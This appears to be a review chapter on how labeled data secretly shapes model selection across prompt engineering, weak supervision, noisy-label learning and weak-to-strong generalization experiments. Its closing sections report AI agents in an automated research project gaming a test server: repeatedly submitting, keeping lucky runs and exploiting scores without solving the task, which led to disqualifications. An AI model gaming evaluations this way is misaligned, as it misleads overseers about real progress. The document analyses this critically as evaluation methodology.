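Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, chose prompts by looking only at the model's predictions on unlabeled examples. They calculated the mutual information between the input and the answer, which measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the answer:

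mutual information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Here H is the entropy in bits, the same quantity that entropy minimization penalizes in semi-supervised learning. The first term is high when the model's answers vary across examples, which rules out prompts that make the model give every example the same label. The second term is low when the model is confident about each example.

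Suppose a user has four film reviews, the first two positive and the last two negative, and is choosing among three wordings. The probabilities below are invented.

| Wording | Probability of "positive" for reviews 1 to 4 | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.40 |

The model is equally confident with all three, but with B it labels every review positive, so B scores almost zero. A and C tie, even though A gets every review right and C gets every one wrong, because swapping the labels does not change mutual information. The criterion therefore relies on the model getting the labels the right way round.

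Sorensen and colleagues wrote 20 prompts for each of eight datasets and tested them on models with 124 million to 175 billion parameters. With the largest, a version of GPT-3, selecting prompts by mutual information gave a better-than-average prompt on all eight datasets and the best prompt on three. On average, the selected prompt closed 90% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. Perez and colleagues' criteria had closed 20 to 40% of that gap with five labels.

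The two figures are not directly comparable, since the tasks and prompts differed and Sorensen and colleagues used 500 unlabeled examples. They also made a more direct comparison on GPT-3, selecting prompts either by accuracy on between 2 and 256 labeled examples or by mutual information on the same examples without their labels. Mutual information did better when there were few examples, but accuracy often did better when there were more.

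The method was less reliable on smaller models and on two datasets, COPA and WiC. On these datasets, almost no prompt beat guessing except with the largest model, and even then accuracy would have dropped sharply without the top-scoring prompt. As a safeguard, Sorensen and colleagues suggest averaging the predictions of the five prompts with the highest mutual information.

Sorensen and colleagues expected the method to work because they thought GPT-3 was well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time. If further training makes a model overconfident, its confidence is a less reliable guide to which prompt is best. The calculation is simplest when the model chooses from a fixed list of short answers. Sorensen and colleagues did not test summaries or translations.

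### Few-shot image models and CLIP

Researchers also adapt image models to new tasks with few labels, often starting from CLIP. Some methods, such as CoOp, keep the model's weights fixed and train a prompt made of numerical vectors instead of words, while others insert small trainable modules called adapters. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list unrealistic model selection among the faults of earlier tests. They say researchers either tuned settings on a large validation set from the target dataset, as CLIP's developers did, or used default settings that differed between datasets, as CoOp's did.

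Luo and colleagues first tested whether the same settings could work for every task. They drew ten tasks from EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, with one labeled image per class. The best learning rate for the pretrained part of the network varied 25-fold between tasks, and the best number of epochs ranged from 15 to 40. Some of this variation is probably noise, since settings that perform almost equally well can swap ranks by chance. But a poor choice can still greatly reduce accuracy, which ranged from around 20% to more than 60% on a single task across the settings they tried.

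Cross-validation did not solve the problem. With one image per class there is nothing to split, and with two to four, each split can hold out only one image from a class. Cross-validation also trains on fewer images than the final model will have, and the best settings can change with the number of images. In their experiments, it did worse than the settings that worked best on average for the dataset, especially with few images per class, although those average settings were chosen by oracle selection.

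Like Schick and Schütze, they combined candidates instead of choosing one. They trained a classifier with every setting in a small grid and averaged the classifiers' raw scores for each class. The table shows accuracy with one labeled image per class, averaged over 50 tasks, for nine combinations of learning rates.

| Dataset | Worst setting | Average setting | Best setting | All nine combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
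| EuroSAT | 42.5% | 60.0% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| Aircraft | 60.5% | 61.4% | 61.9% | 63.4% |

Combining the nine models came close to oracle selection on EuroSAT and beat it on Aircraft. The user has to train nine models instead of one, and the grid still needs a center. Luo and colleagues took the center from settings tuned on a separate dataset, so their method also borrows settings. Their results stayed stable when they spaced the grid's learning rates three, five or ten times apart.

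They used this procedure to compare methods for adapting CLIP on ten datasets, with 600 tasks from each dataset and at most ten training images per class. The table shows average accuracy on the classes used for adaptation and on new classes.

| Method | Classes used for adaptation | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 69.1% | 69.3% |
| CoOp (trained prompt) | 80.1% | 66.8% |
| CoCoOp (trained prompt) | 81.5% | 64.4% |
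| MaPLe (trained prompts) | 81.1% | 68.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model | 82.7% | 71.3% |

Luo and colleagues tested six specialized methods, and all six did worse than unadapted CLIP on new classes. Ordinary fine-tuning beat them on both measures. When the researchers adapted only the image half of CLIP, two adapter methods reached 81.4% and 81.7%, against 81.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, with confidence intervals of about one point either way. They concluded that research on few-shot adaptation of models like CLIP was not making progress.

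This resembles the 2018 retest of semi-supervised learning, in which a properly tuned baseline removed much of the apparent gain. But Luo and colleagues changed the datasets and task sampling as well as the selection procedure, so how much of the earlier methods' advantage came from validation labels can't be determined from their results. Their procedure is also designed to penalize methods that are sensitive to their settings. That is fair to a user without validation labels, but it may understate how well a sensitive method performs when labels are available.

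### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Validation labels are still part of ordinary practice. The advice on example order in *Order Matters* (2025) is one case, and Luo and colleagues were still arguing against large validation sets in 2026.

The same accounting applies to automatic prompt optimization. A common kind of optimizer, like the self-rewriting loops that Hu and Tang studied in 2026, keeps whichever version of a prompt scores best on labeled examples. The finished prompt may contain no examples and so look zero-shot, but its label budget should include the examples used for scoring, which numbered 16 to 256 in those loops.

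A small selection set needs few labels, but Hu and Tang found that it inflates the winning candidate's score. A trustworthy estimate of the optimized prompt's accuracy therefore requires more labeled examples that the optimizer has never used, and these also count toward the label budget.

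## 2023: Weak supervision and its clean validation labels

Few-shot methods learn from a handful of true labels, while weak supervision promises to train without any by using labels from rules. Researchers still used true labels, which this field calls clean labels, to choose hyperparameters and stopping points. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) measured how much the methods depended on these clean labels, building on criticisms of semi-supervised learning from 2018 and of few-shot prompting from 2021.

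### How rules label text

One rule for film reviews labels a review positive if it contains "beautiful", "handsome" or "talented". Another labels it negative if it contains "than this", "than the film" or "than the movie". The review "A talented cast, but the book was better than the movie" gets both labels, and many reviews get neither. The simplest label model settles conflicts by taking the most common label. Others first estimate each rule's accuracy, usually without true labels, and give the more accurate rules more weight.

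After people write the rules, a program can label any amount of text with almost no extra work, but many of the labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues used eight English datasets from WRENCH, a benchmark that supplies the rules. The table gives the accuracy of the label that the rules most often assign to each text. For the last two datasets, which involve finding and classifying names, it gives the F1 score, which penalizes both missed names and false ones.

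| Dataset | Task | Classes | Rules | Score of the weak labels | Clean validation examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | News topics | 4 | 9 | 81.2 | 12,000 |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 2 | 5 | 73.9 | 2,500 |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 2 | 8 | 73.3 | 3,800 |
| TREC | Types of question | 6 | 68 | 62.6 | 500 |
| SemEval | Relations between things in a sentence | 9 | 164 | 77.3 | about 200 |
| ChemProt | Relations between chemicals and proteins | 10 | 26 | 55.1 | 1,607 |
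| CoNLL-03 | Names in news | 4 | 16 | 60.4 | 3,250 |
| OntoNotes 5.0 | Names in several kinds of text | 18 | 17 | 58.9 | 5,000 |

### Five ways to train on weak labels

Zhu and colleagues tested five methods, all starting from the pretrained language model RoBERTa-base. Plain fine-tuning treats the weak labels as correct and relies on early stopping to end training before the model learns the rules' mistakes.

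L2R gives each weakly labeled example a weight. At every step, it checks whether training on that example would also reduce the loss on a batch of clean examples:

weight of example i ∝ max(0, gᵢ · g_clean)

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i and g_clean is the gradient on the clean batch. If the two point in opposite directions, the example gets a weight of zero. MLC instead trains a second network to correct the weak labels, and evaluates the corrections by the resulting classifier's performance on clean examples. In both methods the clean "validation" labels influence every training step, so they are closer to training data than to validation data.

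BOND and COSINE use self-training, which resembles the pseudo-labeling of semi-supervised learning. The model first trains on the weak labels and stops early. A copy, the teacher, then relabels the data, and a student model trains on the labels the teacher is confident about. Periodically, the student replaces the teacher. COSINE adds a loss term that pulls together the internal representations of texts with the same predicted label and pushes apart those with different ones. COSINE had the best published results on WRENCH.

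The more elaborate methods also have more to tune. Zhu and colleagues list search ranges that allow nine combinations of settings for plain fine-tuning, 72 for BOND and 216 for COSINE.

With the full clean validation sets used to select models, all of these methods beat the weak labels. But when Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the validation sets, without any weak labels, it beat every weakly supervised method in all but one case. They used the same settings for all datasets and trained for 6,000 steps without early stopping, so this baseline needed no additional validation labels.

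### Selecting a model without clean labels

Zhu and colleagues tested whether weak supervision methods work without clean validation labels by choosing settings and stopping points in three ways. They used the clean validation set, the same validation texts with weak labels from the rules, or no validation data. With no validation data, they drew five groups of settings at random. L2R and MLC need validation data to run, so Zhu and colleagues tested them only in the first two ways.

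A trained model is worth having only if it labels new text better than the rules do. Zhu and colleagues therefore applied the rules to the test set too and reported the relative gain over them:

G = (score of the trained model − score of the weak labels) / score of the weak labels

A model that scores 87.2 on AGNews, where the rules score 81.2, has a relative gain of about 7%. The same six-point improvement on ChemProt would be a gain of about 11%, because the rules score lower there.

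Every method had a positive average gain when the validation labels were clean. With weak validation labels, the gains nearly disappeared, and the chosen models did no better than models with random settings.

Weak labels are unreliable for validation because the rules that produce them make systematic mistakes. On IMDb, a perfect classifier would agree with the weak labels only about 74% of the time, while a model that copied them exactly would agree 100% of the time, so a weakly labeled validation set favors the copy. Zhu and colleagues' training curves fit this explanation. Early in training, RoBERTa predicted the clean labels better than the weak labels it was learning from, but it later drifted toward the weak ones. Stopping at the right moment gives a model that is better than its training labels, but that moment cannot be found using weak validation labels.

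The early advantage comes from pretraining. Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two models pretrained on only 1 million and 10 million words. These models fitted the weak labels better than the clean ones throughout training and struggled to beat the rules at any point.

### Thirty clean labels per class, or ten

Zhu and colleagues next asked how many clean labels the methods need for validation. They drew 5 to 50 labels per class for the classification datasets and 50 to 500 labeled sentences for the name-finding datasets, and used them only for validation. A few labels were usually enough for the methods to beat the rules. The gains typically leveled off at about 30 labels per class or 200 sentences, although most methods kept improving on IMDb.

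For a task with two classes, that is only 60 labels. At 85% accuracy, a score on 60 examples has a standard deviation of 4.6 points, which is too much to tell similar models apart. Selection probably works anyway because the candidates are very different, with some having drifted toward the rules and others not. Small validation sets were enough for tuning on medical images for the same reason.

The same clean labels could also be used for training. Zhu and colleagues trained RoBERTa directly on as many clean labels as they gave COSINE for validation. Besides ordinary fine-tuning, they tried LoRA, adapters and BitFit, which adjust only a small part of the model or small added modules.

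COSINE beat training directly on the clean labels when those labels were extremely scarce, which Zhu and colleagues put at fewer than five per class. Five was the smallest number they tried, so the boundary is approximate. With ten per class, LoRA beat COSINE on three of the four text classification datasets. On AGNews, COSINE was still about one point ahead of LoRA at 20 per class, but adapters beat COSINE. On the two relation datasets, direct training took 10 to 20 labels per class to overtake COSINE. In named entity recognition, it overtook COSINE at 50 sentences on CoNLL-03 and at 400 on OntoNotes, where 400 was about 0.3% of the weakly labeled sentences COSINE had trained on.

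This comparison slightly favors direct training, because the crossing point on AGNews depends on which of four fine-tuning methods is used, and a user with 80 labels would not know in advance that adapters were the right choice. On the other hand, Zhu and colleagues fixed the settings of these methods without looking at test scores, and better settings may exist. They also point out that few-shot prompting can do still better on a single task. An earlier team had reached 85.9% on AGNews with four labeled examples in total, using GPT-3, a far larger model, while COSINE needed 20 examples to reach 84.2%.

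### Weak labels first, then clean ones

A user can train on both weak and clean labels. In the fourth experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained models on weak labels with COSINE, L2R or plain fine-tuning, using the clean labels for validation, and then continued training on the clean labels for another 6,000 steps.

The extra step helped in most cases, and plain fine-tuning gained the most. Plain fine-tuning on weak and then clean labels matched or beat the two elaborate methods, even with five clean labels per class. L2R gained less and got worse on Yelp and OntoNotes, perhaps because it had already used the clean labels in the first stage. On AGNews, one training run took about 0.2 hours for plain fine-tuning, 0.6 for COSINE and 2.0 for L2R, not counting the larger search for settings.

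Two simpler ways of combining the labels did worse in most cases. One mixed the clean examples into the weak training set, and the other filled half of every batch with clean examples.

*Stronger Than You Think*, a benchmark paper replying to Zhu and colleagues, reruns the main comparison with plain fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy in percent and leaves out SemEval, whose validation set is too small for 50 labels per class.

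| Dataset | Clean only, 5 per class | Weak only, 5 per class | Weak then clean, 5 per class | Clean only, 50 per class | Weak only, 50 per class | Weak then clean, 50 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 76.9 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 87.5 | 85.9 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 76.7 | 84.3 | 91.5 | 94.7 | 86.8 | 94.3 |
| IMDb | 63.0 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 86.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| TREC | 60.3 | 66.2 | 81.5 | 91.1 | 67.8 | 91.0 |
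| ChemProt | 42.0 | 51.8 | 57.3 | 70.7 | 58.3 | 73.7 |
| Average | 63.8 | 74.1 | 78.3 | 86.2 | 76.7 | 87.0 |

In the "weak only" columns, the clean labels still determine when training stops. Adding weak labels raises the average over clean labels alone by 14.5 points with five clean labels per class, but by 0.8 points with 50. Zhu and colleagues found that at 50 per class, weak supervision added less than one point on six of their eight datasets. So their results are much stronger evidence against the elaborate methods than against weak labels themselves, which are valuable when clean labels are very scarce.

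Zhu and colleagues also tested which clean labels help most in the second stage by varying the share of clean examples whose weak label was already correct. Performance was best when that share was around 50% and dropped substantially above 70%. Clean examples are most useful where they contradict the rules. In a random sample, the share of correct weak labels roughly matches the accuracy of the rules, which is 81% on AGNews. A user can only find the contradictions by labeling the examples first.

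They recommended that papers state how a method selects its models and how much that selection depends on clean data. They also recommended reporting how many clean labels direct training needs to match the method, and comparing any method that uses clean labels with the simple two-stage baseline. The cases they listed as untested include languages without strong pretrained models and weak labels from another language model, as in weak-to-strong experiments.

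### Harder tasks and better rules

*Stronger Than You Think* (2025) argues that Zhu and colleagues reached their conclusion because their datasets were easy. Its benchmark has five text classification tasks with many classes, rare classes or specialist content. It measures the crossover point, the number of clean labels at which training on clean labels alone catches up with the better of the two weakly supervised approaches. This was below 200 labels on four of six WRENCH datasets, but above 1,000 on two of the new tasks, which cover bank customers' questions (Banking77) and product reviews (Amazon31).

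The two papers look much closer when labels are counted per class. The table shows selected results as accuracy, except for Claude9, a task of finding unfair clauses in terms of service, which uses macro F1.

| Task | Classes | Clean labels | Clean labels per class | Clean only | Weak then clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 77 | 250 | 3 | 57.1 | 75.2 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 500 | 6 | 75.2 | 82.2 |
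| Banking77 | 77 | 1,000 | 13 | 84.9 | 86.5 |
| MASSIVE18 (requests to voice assistants) | 18 | 127 | 7 | 75.3 | 81.1 |
| MASSIVE18 (requests to voice assistants) | 18 | 508 | 28 | 85.5 | 86.3 |
| Amazon31 | 31 | 363 | 12 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Amazon31 | 31 | 1,451 | 47 | 73.6 | 74.3 |
| Claude9 | 9 | 200 | 22 | 34.7 | 58.2 |

Much as in the 2023 results, weak labels help a lot when there are fewer than ten clean labels per class, and soon after that they add one to three points. Claude9 fits this pattern despite looking like an exception, because more than 90% of its sentences belong to one class. A random sample of 200 therefore contains fewer than 20 sentences from the other eight classes combined, or about two per class. The newer benchmark also shows that ten labels per class can mean hundreds of labels in total, and that examples of rare classes are hard to find.

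The benchmark's clean label counts also leave out the labeled examples that rule writers looked at to find useful patterns. They used 250 each for Banking77, MASSIVE18 and Amazon31, and 24 for Claude9, all from the training set. Adding them for Banking77 raises the first row's 250 labels to 500, and training directly on 500 clean labels gives 75.2%, the same as the weakly supervised model. A user could recover the advantage by using the same 250 examples for both writing rules and the second training stage, though they may help less in the second stage because the rules probably already get many of them right.

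Better rules can also raise the crossover point. The benchmark's team revised the ChemProt rules with the help of a doctoral student in neuroscience, using word positions and stricter keywords. The rules' precision rose from 0.55 to 0.63, and the crossover point, measured by F1, rose from about 800 to about 1,600 labels. The gain in accuracy was smaller. The team also reused the English MASSIVE18 rules for other languages by machine-translating the texts into English first. This took no extra work on the rules, whereas hand labeling takes new work in each language. The crossover points in Chinese and Japanese were above 1,000 labels.

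Language models can also write the rules. GPT-4o's rules covered almost all the Amazon31 reviews but were right only 26% of the time, while the team's own rules covered 63% and were right 70% of the time. This comparison is out of date because GPT-4o was released in 2024 and current models are much stronger.

### When imperfect labels can choose a model

Weak validation labels failed in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, but whether imperfect labels can select a good model depends on how they went wrong. In the simplest case, each label is wrong with probability ε, whatever the example, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1 classes. A model with true accuracy a then agrees with the noisy labels at the rate

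noisy accuracy = (1 − ε) · a + ε / (K − 1) · (1 − a)

With two classes and 30% wrong labels, this expected score is 0.3 + 0.4a, where a is the model's true accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy scores 66% and one with 80% scores 62%. The better model still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from ten points to four, so telling the two apart takes roughly six times as many labels as it would with clean ones. Noisy labels are often cheap enough to collect that many.

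Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a more general result. They assumed that the chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class, and that within each class the correct label is more common than any particular wrong one. Under these assumptions, a perfect classifier has the highest possible noisy accuracy, and as a model's noisy accuracy approaches that maximum, its true accuracy approaches 100%.

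This does not guarantee that imperfect models are ranked correctly. Suppose two classes are equally common, the labels of the first are always right, and 40% of the second class's examples carry the first class's label. Both assumptions hold. Model A gets 95% of the first class and 60% of the second right, so its true accuracy is 77.5%. Model B gets 85% of the first and 90% of the second right, so its true accuracy is 87.5%. On the noisy labels, A scores 73.5% and B scores 71.5%, so selecting by noisy accuracy picks the worse model.

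Chen and colleagues also calculated that, with 99% probability, a score on 1,000 noisy labels overstates a model's noisy accuracy by at most 4.8 points. Their theorem limits a model's true error to its shortfall in noisy accuracy divided by the smallest gap between the rates of correct and wrong labels. That gap is 0.2 in the example above, so an undetected 4.8-point loss in noisy accuracy could correspond to a 24-point loss in true accuracy.

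Selecting models on noisy labels still often works for images. Chen and colleagues chose a network by its noisy validation accuracy, trained a second network on the first one's predictions, and improved many existing methods, including on a clothing dataset with naturally occurring label errors. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) reports that stopping when noisy validation accuracy starts to fall is reliable on standard image datasets, even when some classes have more errors than others.

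Rules violate the first assumption because whether a rule mislabels a review depends on the words in it, and a model can learn the mistake from those words. Image labels can have errors like this too. In an example from *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021), 40% of labels were wrong and the errors depended on the image. One classifier had a true accuracy of 69.9% but scored only 45.9% on the noisy validation labels, and a worse classifier scored higher. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) measures how much is lost by choosing the model that looks best on noisy labels instead of the truly best one. Across 18 collections of models, the median loss was 3.7 points and the largest was 15.9, on the entailment task RTE.

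A user needs some clean labels to find out which situation applies. Researchers who have clean labels can at least report how much accuracy they would lose without them. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), for example, reports test accuracy both at the epoch chosen on noisy labels and at the best epoch.

### Criteria for candidate labels and missing negatives

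Other kinds of imperfect labels have their own selection criteria, and Wang and colleagues' 2026 review sets out two for partial-label learning. One is the covering rate, the share of predictions that are among the candidate labels. If each wrong label enters the candidate set with the same probability q, a model with accuracy a has an expected covering rate of a + q(1 − a), which rises with a.

The second criterion, approximated accuracy, gives a prediction partial credit equal to the model's probability for the predicted label divided by its total probability for all the candidates. A prediction that is not a candidate gets zero. This allows the candidate sets to depend on the image, provided that every label in a set was equally likely to have produced that set. But it requires the model's probabilities to be accurate, which they often are not early in training.

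In their 2025 benchmark, Wang and colleagues tested both criteria on human labels. Ten crowd workers marked every label they thought possible for each CIFAR-10 image. In the harder version of the dataset, each image keeps only the largest set that any one worker marked, and many of these sets lack the true label, which neither criterion's theory allows. Across 26 algorithms with one network design, selection by covering rate gave an average test accuracy 1.6 points below oracle selection with early stopping. Approximated accuracy fell 8.3 points short despite its looser assumption about labels, probably because it depends on the model's probabilities.

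In positive-unlabeled learning, a user can rewrite accuracy so that it requires no labeled negatives. Let π be the share of positives in the population:

accuracy = 2π · (share of positives the model gets right) + (share of all examples it calls negative) − π

The first share comes from labeled positives and the second from unlabeled examples. The last term is the same for every model, so it does not affect which model is chosen. To use the formula, a user must know or estimate π, and the labeled positives must be a random sample of all positives. If people mostly label the obvious positives, the first share will be too high.

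*Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* compares selection by this formula with oracle selection. On one version of CIFAR-10, using the formula lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 2.6 points for 22 of 23 algorithm variants. The remaining variant, Holistic-PU, fell from 81.8% to 50.2%. Its F1 score shows that the selected model classified nearly every image as positive, which a user could have noticed without any true labels.

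## 2023 to 2026: True labels in weak-to-strong experiments

Zhu and colleagues had left out weak labels that come from another language model. At the end of 2023, a team at OpenAI built a new kind of experiment around such labels in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023). The team asked how people could train a model that outperforms them at a task. Developers train chatbots partly on human judgments of their answers, which works only while people can recognize a good answer. If a model wrote a million lines of complicated code, nobody could reliably judge whether the code was safe to run. As an analogy, the team used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman model.

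### Three models and one ratio

They first trained the small model, the weak supervisor, on true labels for half of a dataset and used it to label the other half. They then trained the large model, the strong student, on those weak labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy, the strong ceiling, estimates what the large model can do with perfect supervision. The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

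PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. Below, one "PGR point" means 0.01.

Burns and colleagues tested GPT-4-family models on three kinds of task: 22 language datasets converted to yes/no questions, chess puzzles, and reward modeling, which means predicting which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. On the language tasks, PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess, it ranged from about zero with the smallest supervisors to over 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modeling, it was usually about 0.1.

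A student can beat its supervisor because it learned a great deal before this training, so the weak labels mainly have to indicate which of its abilities the task requires. But the student can also learn to predict the supervisor's mistakes. With unlimited training data, it would copy them perfectly and end with a PGR of zero.

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a "confidence loss", which trains the student partly on its own guesses:

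training target = (1 − α) · weak label + α · student's own guess, rounded to 0 or 1

If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the student's guess is "yes", the target is 0.7 with α = 0.5 and 0.85 with α = 0.75. A larger α therefore lets the student's guess override the supervisor's label more often. The method resembles pseudo-labeling in semi-supervised learning. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

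### Where true labels entered

Weak-to-strong experiments use some true labels to give the supervisor the limited competence it needs to stand in for a human. They use others to set the ceiling and compute test scores, so that researchers can judge how well the student did. The remaining true labels matter here because they could have shaped how the student was trained.

| Decision | What it was based on |
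|---|---|
| When to stop training on language tasks | Accuracy on held-out weak labels |
| When to stop training on chess and reward modeling | Nothing: a fixed five passes and one pass through the data |
| Hyperparameters for the language tasks | Experiments on smaller models and 8 of the 22 datasets |
| Which methods to develop further | True labels, which the team checked many times |
| Balance between "yes" and "no" examples | True labels, used to drop examples when one class exceeded 55% |
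| Weight α of the confidence loss | 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, with no reason given |

Burns and colleagues disclosed all of this. They also kept their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks out of development, though the appendix implies 14 of 22. The headline medians pool all 22 datasets, including the eight used for tuning.

The holdout protects against settings that work only on the development tasks, but it offers less protection for the choice of method. The team tried about ten other techniques, including several ways of limiting how far training could change the student, and dropped most of them after poor early results. Only true labels can show that a technique failed, because a student that agrees less with its supervisor may be getting better or worse.

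The retained methods worked on different tasks. The confidence loss helped on language tasks when the student was much larger than the supervisor, but slightly hurt smaller students. Training a chain of intermediate models helped on chess but had little effect on language tasks and none on reward modeling. For reward modeling, the best method first trained the student on the text of the chatbot answers, without using data on which ones people preferred. Someone with only weak labels for a fourth kind of task would not know which method to use.

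The weight of the confidence loss is harder to assess. If the team held GPT-4 out strictly, they could not have tuned α on it, and 0.75 may continue a trend they saw in smaller models. A side experiment on images has a similar unexplained difference, with one student trained for 20 passes through the data and a larger one for five. The team was more open about relying on class balance. The confidence loss rounds the student's guesses so that exactly half of each batch become "yes", which is right only because the team had balanced the classes. Rounding this way usually made little difference but helped a lot in a few settings. The team notes that with unbalanced classes, a user should estimate the proportion of "yes" answers from the weak labels.

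The research group EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with open models, using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama model with 8 billion. It used true labels only to train the supervisor and the ceiling model and to run the final test, and it used weak labels to choose when to stop training. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 language datasets where the models had room to improve, so the basic effect does not depend on choosing a stopping point with true labels.

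The confidence loss did less well. It beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but its average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). The models were much smaller than GPT-4, and OpenAI's results suggest that the loss helps little with models this small.

### True labels from other datasets

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) openly used true labels from a different dataset to train the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. When the student was confident that it knew, they trained it on its own answer. Otherwise, they trained it on a smoothed version of the weak label.

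The design is reasonable for someone who has true labels for easier or related tasks. However, those labels count toward the label budget, and the six competing methods did not get them. The new method beat the best competitor by 0.06 to 2.35 points of accuracy across three datasets and two supervisors. Training the predictor on different datasets changed accuracy by up to 0.9 points, so some of these leads are no larger than the effect of the choice of training data. Lang and colleagues used the same four hyperparameter values in every experiment and do not explain how they chose them.

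### What oracle stopping added

Burns and colleagues also measured how much a student would gain if they stopped its training when it scored best against the true test labels. They called this cheating and used it only as a diagnostic.

| Task | Oracle stopping compared with | Gain in PGR points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modeling | End of training | About 5 |
| Language tasks | End of training | 15 |
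| Language tasks | Stopping on weak labels | 10 |
| Language tasks, large gap between models | Stopping on weak labels | 15 |
| Same, with the confidence loss | Stopping on weak labels | About 5 |

On the language tasks, weak labels recovered roughly a third of the gain that true labels would have given. That is better than in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, where choosing settings with weak labels did no better than choosing them at random. This may be because a smaller model's mistakes were hard for the students to imitate. Larger students repeated them less often.

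When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. The confidence loss reduced this decline, so the choice of stopping point mattered less. A method less sensitive to its stopping point needs fewer true labels.

One reward modeling result does depend on oracle stopping. The extra training on chatbot answers raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, and adding oracle stopping brought it to 0.3 to 0.4, comparable to the language and chess results. A user without true labels could not use oracle stopping and would get a lower PGR.

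### How luck inflates PGR

PGR makes luck look larger because it divides by the gap between supervisor and ceiling. Suppose the weak supervisor is 70% accurate, the ceiling is 80%, the test set has 2,000 items, and a team trains 20 students that are all truly 75% accurate. One student's test score has a standard deviation of

s = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,000) = 0.97 points

If the students' errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 1.87 × 0.97 = 1.8 points too high by the best-of-k formula. Dividing by the ten-point gap gives 0.18, so a student with a true PGR of 0.50 would appear to have a PGR of 0.68. With the same test set and a two-point gap, PGR would be overstated by 0.9.

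If the students' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement would fall to 0.13. For 20 equally good checkpoints of a single run, with a correlation of 0.9, it would be about 0.06, or 6 PGR points.

That is as large as the gain from oracle stopping on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that noise may make their best test accuracies slightly too high. Noise cannot explain the whole pattern, since accuracy declined consistently when the gap between models was large, but it could account for much of a 5-point gain. The 15-point gain on the language tasks is harder to explain this way.

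### Agents with unlimited test scores

In 2026 Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gave the weak-to-strong problem to AI agents. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best had a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing code and findings. Within five days, or 800 hours of agent time, they reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

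The agents had no true labels in their working environment. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server, which compared them with the true labels and returned a PGR score. Each score gave them some information about the true labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, "essentially our test set is a validation set". In the most extreme case, an agent trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the run with the best score, used that model to train the next generation, and repeated the process. The agents also found other ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and Anthropic says it detected and disqualified those entries.

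The best-of-k formula gives a rough estimate of how much luck could have raised the agents' PGR. In the example above, the best of 1,000 equally good, independent runs would overstate PGR by 0.31. The agents improved on the human-tuned methods by 0.74, so picking one lucky run is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. But the example's test set and performance gap are invented, and the formula covers only one round of selection. An agent that builds each generation on the last winner can accumulate more bias.

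Wen and colleagues found that capping the number of scored submissions suppressed the gaming only when the cap was as tight as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under any more practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the gaming returned.

A finished method can appear to need no true labels even when its development used them. One method that reached 0.93 repeatedly makes small random changes to the student and keeps moving in directions that make its predictions more confident and more consistent. A consistent student that prefers answer A to answer B still prefers A when their order is swapped, which a program can check on unlabeled examples. The agents had used true labels earlier, when they relied on test scores to decide which methods to keep and improve. As with prompt optimization, the label budget should include the examples used to compute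 those scores.

### New datasets and a production model

The chat result alone does not show how much of it came from better methods and how much from familiarity with the test set. The researchers therefore applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, where the student has to judge whether a solution is correct. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the best human-tuned result. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code.

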